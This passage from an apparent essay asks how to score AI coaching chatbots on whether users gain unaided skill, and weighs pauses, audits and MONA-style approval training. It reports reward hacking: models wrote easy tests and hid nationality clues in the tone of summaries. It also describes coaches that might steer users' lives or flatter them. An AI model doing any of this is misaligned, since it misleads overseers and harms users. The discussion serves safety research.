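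A company can't estimate *U* from *A*, because help can raise one and lower the other. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) showed this happening within a quarter of an hour. In the second experiment, 585 adults worked through fraction problems, about half of them with a chatbot preloaded with the answers. The chatbot helped while it was available. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, while people who had worked alone solved 77%.

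Most of the damage seemed to come from asking the chatbot for answers. People who said they had mainly done this solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped fewer. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, although the two groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

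Other experiments suggest the loss is avoidable. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked on a business problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Access to AI did not detectably harm their answers, and it modestly improved those of people with less education. In both experiments the unaided test came straight after the help, so neither shows what months of coaching would do, and a company would have to measure that in its own users.

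#### A two-week pause

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long pause is practical. The researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and they checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants completed several longer surveys and brief daily ones.

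People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so even a coach that never says anything affectionate could replace the colleague Ruth used to consult in the staff room.

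The experiment also shows how long a pause needs to be. The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. Participants who had stopped also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, but this difference appeared only in a survey two weeks after the pause ended. A company that tested people after one day without their coach would mostly measure the inconvenience of losing it.

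Zhao and colleagues measured how people felt and whom they saw but did not test their skills, so a coaching company would have to add a test of the skill it coaches. Compliance would also be a problem. Among people who finished the study, only 81% of those asked to stop for two weeks did so, even with an $80 bonus.

### The score

The formula rewards a coach for improving what users can do alone, and penalises it if they come to rely on it more:

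Score = rise in *U* − λ × any widening of the gap between *A* and *U*

The gap, *A* − *U*, is what the user loses when the coach is unavailable. If it narrows or stays the same, there is no penalty. The weight given to a widening gap is λ (lambda), here 0.5.

Three invented users show how this works. Ruth practises with the coach and gradually does more on her own. Martin, a newly promoted manager, wanted to learn to handle difficult conversations with his staff, but he has the coach write every awkward message and sends it unchanged. Agnes has had serious memory problems since a stroke and uses the coach to plan her days.

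| User | *U* and *A* at the start | *U* and *A* six months later | Rise in *U* | Widening of the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40 and 50 | 65 and 68 | 25 | None (from 10 to 3) | 25 |
| Martin | 40 and 50 | 38 and 70 | −2 | 22 (from 10 to 32) | −2 − 0.5 × 22 = −13 |
| Agnes | 30 and 55 | 30 and 55 | 0 | None (25 throughout) | 0 |

Martin uses the coach more than the other two and likes it the most. His messages are better than ever, and *A* has gone up by 20 points, but he has learned nothing. When an employee bursts into tears in his office, he has no idea what to say. The company would still count him as its greatest success if it went by return rates or thumbs-up ratings.

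User ratings would not expose dependence, and a model trained to predict those ratings might not either. Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model, which its makers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Users' moods can also mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots that sought a relationship with users made them feel slightly better in the moment, but the effect faded, and users' emotional and social health was no better after a month.

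#### How strict the penalty is

Two of Martin's 13 lost points come from the fall in *U*, which could easily be measurement error, and the other 11 come from the widening gap. Whenever the gap widens, the formula with λ at 0.5 equals 1.5 times the rise in *U* minus half the rise in *A*, so a coach scores above zero only if the user keeps more than a third of the improvement when the coach is switched off. With λ at 1, the user would have to keep more than half.

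This can look unfair, because a user whose *U* rose by 5 and *A* by 20 would score −2.5 despite now doing better both with the coach and without it. Such a user isn't strictly dependent. The penalty is better understood as a warning, because someone with a wide gap between *A* and *U* has little reason to practise and a lot to lose if the service closes. That standard makes sense for a coach, whose users have said they want to learn, but not for a translation app.

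Users should therefore say which kind of help they want. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting them choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them and a coach that challenges them. If Martin had chosen the concierge, the formula would not apply to him. But a company could avoid bad scores by steering everyone towards that setting, so an auditor should check how the company presents the choice.

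#### The closest published proposal

*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller formula for chatbots that give emotional support. It adds up scores for single replies, whole conversations, the user's abilities over time and the way the service ends. The abilities are regulating emotions, coping actively, making one's own decisions and staying connected to other people. The company would maximise the total while keeping dependence below a set maximum and autonomy and social connection above set minimums. In training, each breach of a limit would lower the score by an adjustable weight, which works much like λ.

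Wang and colleagues measure dependence as the share of emotional episodes that a user takes to the chatbot rather than handling alone or with other people. This is easier to collect than *U*, but it counts use, so it would have missed Ines's dependence on her brother. They do say the share needs interpreting alongside changes in ability.

Their formula is also untested, and the measurements it needs are rare. In a sample of 91 papers on emotional-support chatbots and related systems, they found none that measured users' abilities or followed people over time. They read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed a few.

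### A user who will always need help

Agnes scores 0, the same as a user the coach didn't help. But she manages far better with the coach than without it, and practice will not restore her memory. If the company applied the second clause literally, the coach would begin to withdraw because she had stopped improving.

The rule therefore needs a maintenance exception for people with lasting conditions. For them, a good result would be a high *A* and a *U* that falls no faster than it would have without the coach. If Agnes would have slipped from 30 to 20 on her own, perhaps because missed appointments made her stop going out, the coach has preserved 10 points that the formula doesn't show. She should also have a backup for when the service is down, such as a printed list by the kettle and a neighbour who knows about it.

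Companies would be tempted to put profitable users in this category, much as a therapist can relabel stalled therapy as safety monitoring. A company could claim, for example, that Martin has a lasting difficulty with confrontation. To limit this, a clinician whom the company doesn't pay could confirm the condition and review it every year. The company could also publish the share of its users who are exempt, and somebody should investigate if that share rose from 3% to 30%.

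### How the rule could go wrong

#### Pushing away people who need help

A company that wants good scores could end coaching early or refer difficult users elsewhere. Even well-meant safeguards can cause needless referrals. Clinicians reviewing Grow Therapy's coach found that its safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services they didn't need. The company adjusted the thresholds and reported fewer false alarms and no loss in detecting real danger.

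In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, people with depression in Hong Kong who helped design a chatbot raised a related problem. Some felt that abrupt safety messages cut off the conversation when continued empathy might have helped more. The clinicians involved considered safety checks non-negotiable, but disliked the sudden switch from talking to redirecting.

The company should therefore count a referral as successful only when the user has reached the other source of help. Until then, the coach should stay available, even if it helps only a little. This matters most for someone like Owen, whose county has one psychologist.

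#### Counting dropouts as successes

Someone who stops using a coach may have learned to manage alone or given up. Suppose 100 people start, and the 60 who are still there after six months have gained 15 points on average. The company could truthfully advertise that 15-point gain, but the average for all 100 would be 9 points if the 40 who left gained nothing, and 5 if they lost 10 points each.

Leaving out people who quit can distort research too. *Living with AI Companions* described how people's relationships with chatbots had changed over a year, but its comparison covered only the 331 people who still used them, not the 108 who had stopped. That is fine for studying continuing relationships, but it can't show how people in general fared. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people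 who remained in the two groups may have differed. A coaching company should try to follow up everyone who started, pay them for answering, and report how much the result would change under different assumptions about those it couldn't reach.

#### Stock phrases

If raters reward a coach for encouraging human contact, it may learn to end every reply with "Have you talked to a friend about this?" Colin would see that question every night at half past eleven, when his friends are asleep. The question is easy to add and could score well on any test for supportive wording.

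Raters can reduce this problem by reading several weeks of conversation and checking whether each suggestion suited the person. Asking Colin whether his daughter could stay with her mother one Wednesday, so that he could go to the carers' group, is worth more than 40 general reminders. Finding out whether he went would be better still.

#### Natural recovery

Many people who sign up for coaching would have improved anyway, as many therapy clients would. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, found that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell while people used a chatbot. The study's model predicted larger falls for people who started with worse symptoms. The chatbot may have helped these people most, but the study had no comparison group to rule out natural recovery. The researchers treated the result as a reason to run controlled trials.

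*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* had a better design. It compared a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT against no intervention over three weeks, and both chatbot groups ended with fewer symptoms of depression than the control group. Adding a pause at the end of such a trial would give a fair estimate of *U*.

A comparison group could change all three users' results. If teachers like Ruth typically go from 40 to 55 in six months without a coach, her coach probably accounts for about 10 of the 25 points she gained. If new managers typically go from 40 to 50 as they gain experience, Martin is 12 points worse off than he would have been, a serious loss that his small fall in *U* doesn't show. These are averages, so the formula is much more reliable for judging a coach's effect across hundreds of users than its effect on one.

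#### Pauses that put people at risk

Some users would find a fortnight without the coach distressing, and a few might be in danger. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about lost companions, found that people who thought a companion might be recoverable often tried repeatedly to restore it, and some got stuck in the attempt. Most users of a coach will be less attached than these people were, but the company should still announce the pause in advance and say when the coach will return.

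The company should exclude anyone at risk of suicide or in the middle of a crisis, and let everyone else end the pause at any time. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many of those who would have struggled most. Results from a voluntary pause will therefore tend to underestimate dependence. For people who can't safely stop, the company could rely on their accounts of past outages and on short exercises without hints. This evidence is weaker, but collecting it doesn't require taking support away from someone like Owen.

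### Why training can't simply aim for independence

Suppose the company wants to train its coach to produce more users like Ruth. In September she asks the coach to write a reply to a parent's email. The coach can write one, which she will like, or ask what she wants the parent to understand, which may irritate her. The benefit of the question appears in November, when she handles a meeting alone. Myopic training rewards a response only for its immediate effect, so it would favour the finished email.

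Rewarding the coach for Ruth's score six months later is the obvious remedy, but by then she may have exchanged 600 messages with it, changed classes and made a friend in the next classroom. Her score can't show which of the coach's replies helped. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Longer delays make the feedback sparser and noisier, and training tends to optimize for whatever signal is plentiful.

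Companies already use a partial solution for engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trains its recommendations on early signs of long-term use, including deeper sessions and return visits. A coaching company could look for early signs of a rising *U*, such as Ruth writing her own first draft. But the coach might then learn to produce this sign without improving her skill, by getting her to type a line or two before it rewrote the whole email.

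Even a perfect measure of the later outcome would create a worse problem, because teaching Ruth is only one of many ways to raise her *U*. She would cope better with parents if she moved to a job where she rarely met any. She would sleep better, and score better, if she left a partner she argues with. A coach trained on the final score could learn to nudge her towards either. It could also learn to discourage her before the first test, so that she started from a lower *U*, or to give Martin worse help, so that *A* didn't rise and the gap didn't widen. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high score.

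### Reward, approval or audit

The company can avoid this by asking experts to judge each reply's likely effects in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest total reward, now and later:

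reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second part with a forecast:

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The AI coach's immediate reward could reflect whether a reply is accurate and clear. The overseer, an experienced human coach, would then estimate whether the reply will leave Ruth better able to manage, without seeing what happened to her. The AI would receive its reward for a good question in September that same month. It would get no extra reward if a remark that pushes her towards leaving her partner later raises her score, and the overseer could mark that remark down at once.

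Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in their model, a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can gain by influencing every later state and reward, while one trained with MONA can gain only by influencing the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA system therefore has no incentive to set up a payoff for itself in November.

They tested the method in three simple settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that poor programs passed. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests. In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used its summaries to decide on the applications. The invented data made nationality a useful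 clue. Ordinary training taught the model to signal the applicant's nationality covertly through the tone of the summary, and MONA did not.

The hidden clue came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each application, and approved summaries that led to good decisions. A coaching company's experts must therefore rate the September reply without looking up Ruth's November score. If they look, the coach can again be rewarded for anything that raises the score, including things the experts would have rejected.

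#### What approval can't fix

MONA doesn't stop a system from getting a high reward with a single bad action. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example. If the human coaches who rate replies prefer warm, agreeable ones, they will train a warm, agreeable coach. The raters may also be wrong about what helps, and the coach won't learn good techniques that experts wouldn't recognise. The experiments with language models had only two steps and used a small model from 2024, so nobody knows how well MONA would work over six months of coaching.

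Experts also need to see enough of the conversation. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a proof that step-by-step scores lead to the best final outcome only if the actions they rank highest are also among the best for that outcome. It warns that a score based on the latest message alone can miss earlier evidence. Writing Ruth's email for her may be right the first time, on the night before a difficult meeting, but it is wrong the tenth time. An expert who saw only the tenth request couldn't tell it from the first.

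Human coaches can't rate millions of replies, so the company would train a second model to predict their ratings. That model would reproduce the coaches' mistakes and add some of its own, so the company has good reason to check what happens to real users.

#### An outside audit

An auditor would use the formula to measure results without putting the score into training. Each year, the auditor could randomly assign consenting new users to start using the coach immediately or eight months later. After six months, those with the coach would pause for two weeks, and the auditor would compare the two groups' *U*. If changes in *U* typically vary by about 20 points between people, 400 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect an average difference of about four points. The auditor would need to measure *A* only in the group with the coach.

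| Use of the formula | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward in training | Can find helpful methods that no expert thought of | Gives the coach an incentive to steer users' lives or distort the tests |
| As a guide for experts who approve replies | Credits a good reply at once and limits the incentive to steer | Depends on experts' foresight and can reward flattery |
| As an outside audit | Shows whether users manage better alone | Takes months, and the harm may already have happened |

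It is probably best to train the coach on expert approval and audit it on outcomes. Anderson and colleagues are more open to training on outcomes. They would use voluntary follow-ups for evaluation first, then as training signals once researchers have validated them. Training on outcomes may be safe for narrow ones, such as whether a user can now solve a type of equation. It is riskier for broad ones, such as how well someone copes with life, because these depend on many decisions that no coach should be making.

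The audit can also end up acting as a reward. If the company tests 50 versions of its coach and keeps the one with the highest score, it is selecting for whatever produced that score, just as the firm in the A/B test selected for return visits. The auditor should therefore run few tests, keep the exercises secret, and report whether the coach met a minimum standard instead of ranking versions. The experts who approve replies can still learn from a failure. If the audit finds many users like Martin, the experts can read his conversations, see that the coach wrote every message for him, and start marking such replies down. This is safer than fitting the approval model directly to the audit scores, because the experts understand why they are marking the replies down.

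Follow-ups also raise privacy concerns, since a company that asks how Ruth is sleeping and whom she has talked to will hold sensitive information about her. The auditor could collect the answers and give the company only group results. Ruth should be able to refuse to answer without losing access to the coach, even though each refusal makes the audit a little less reliable.
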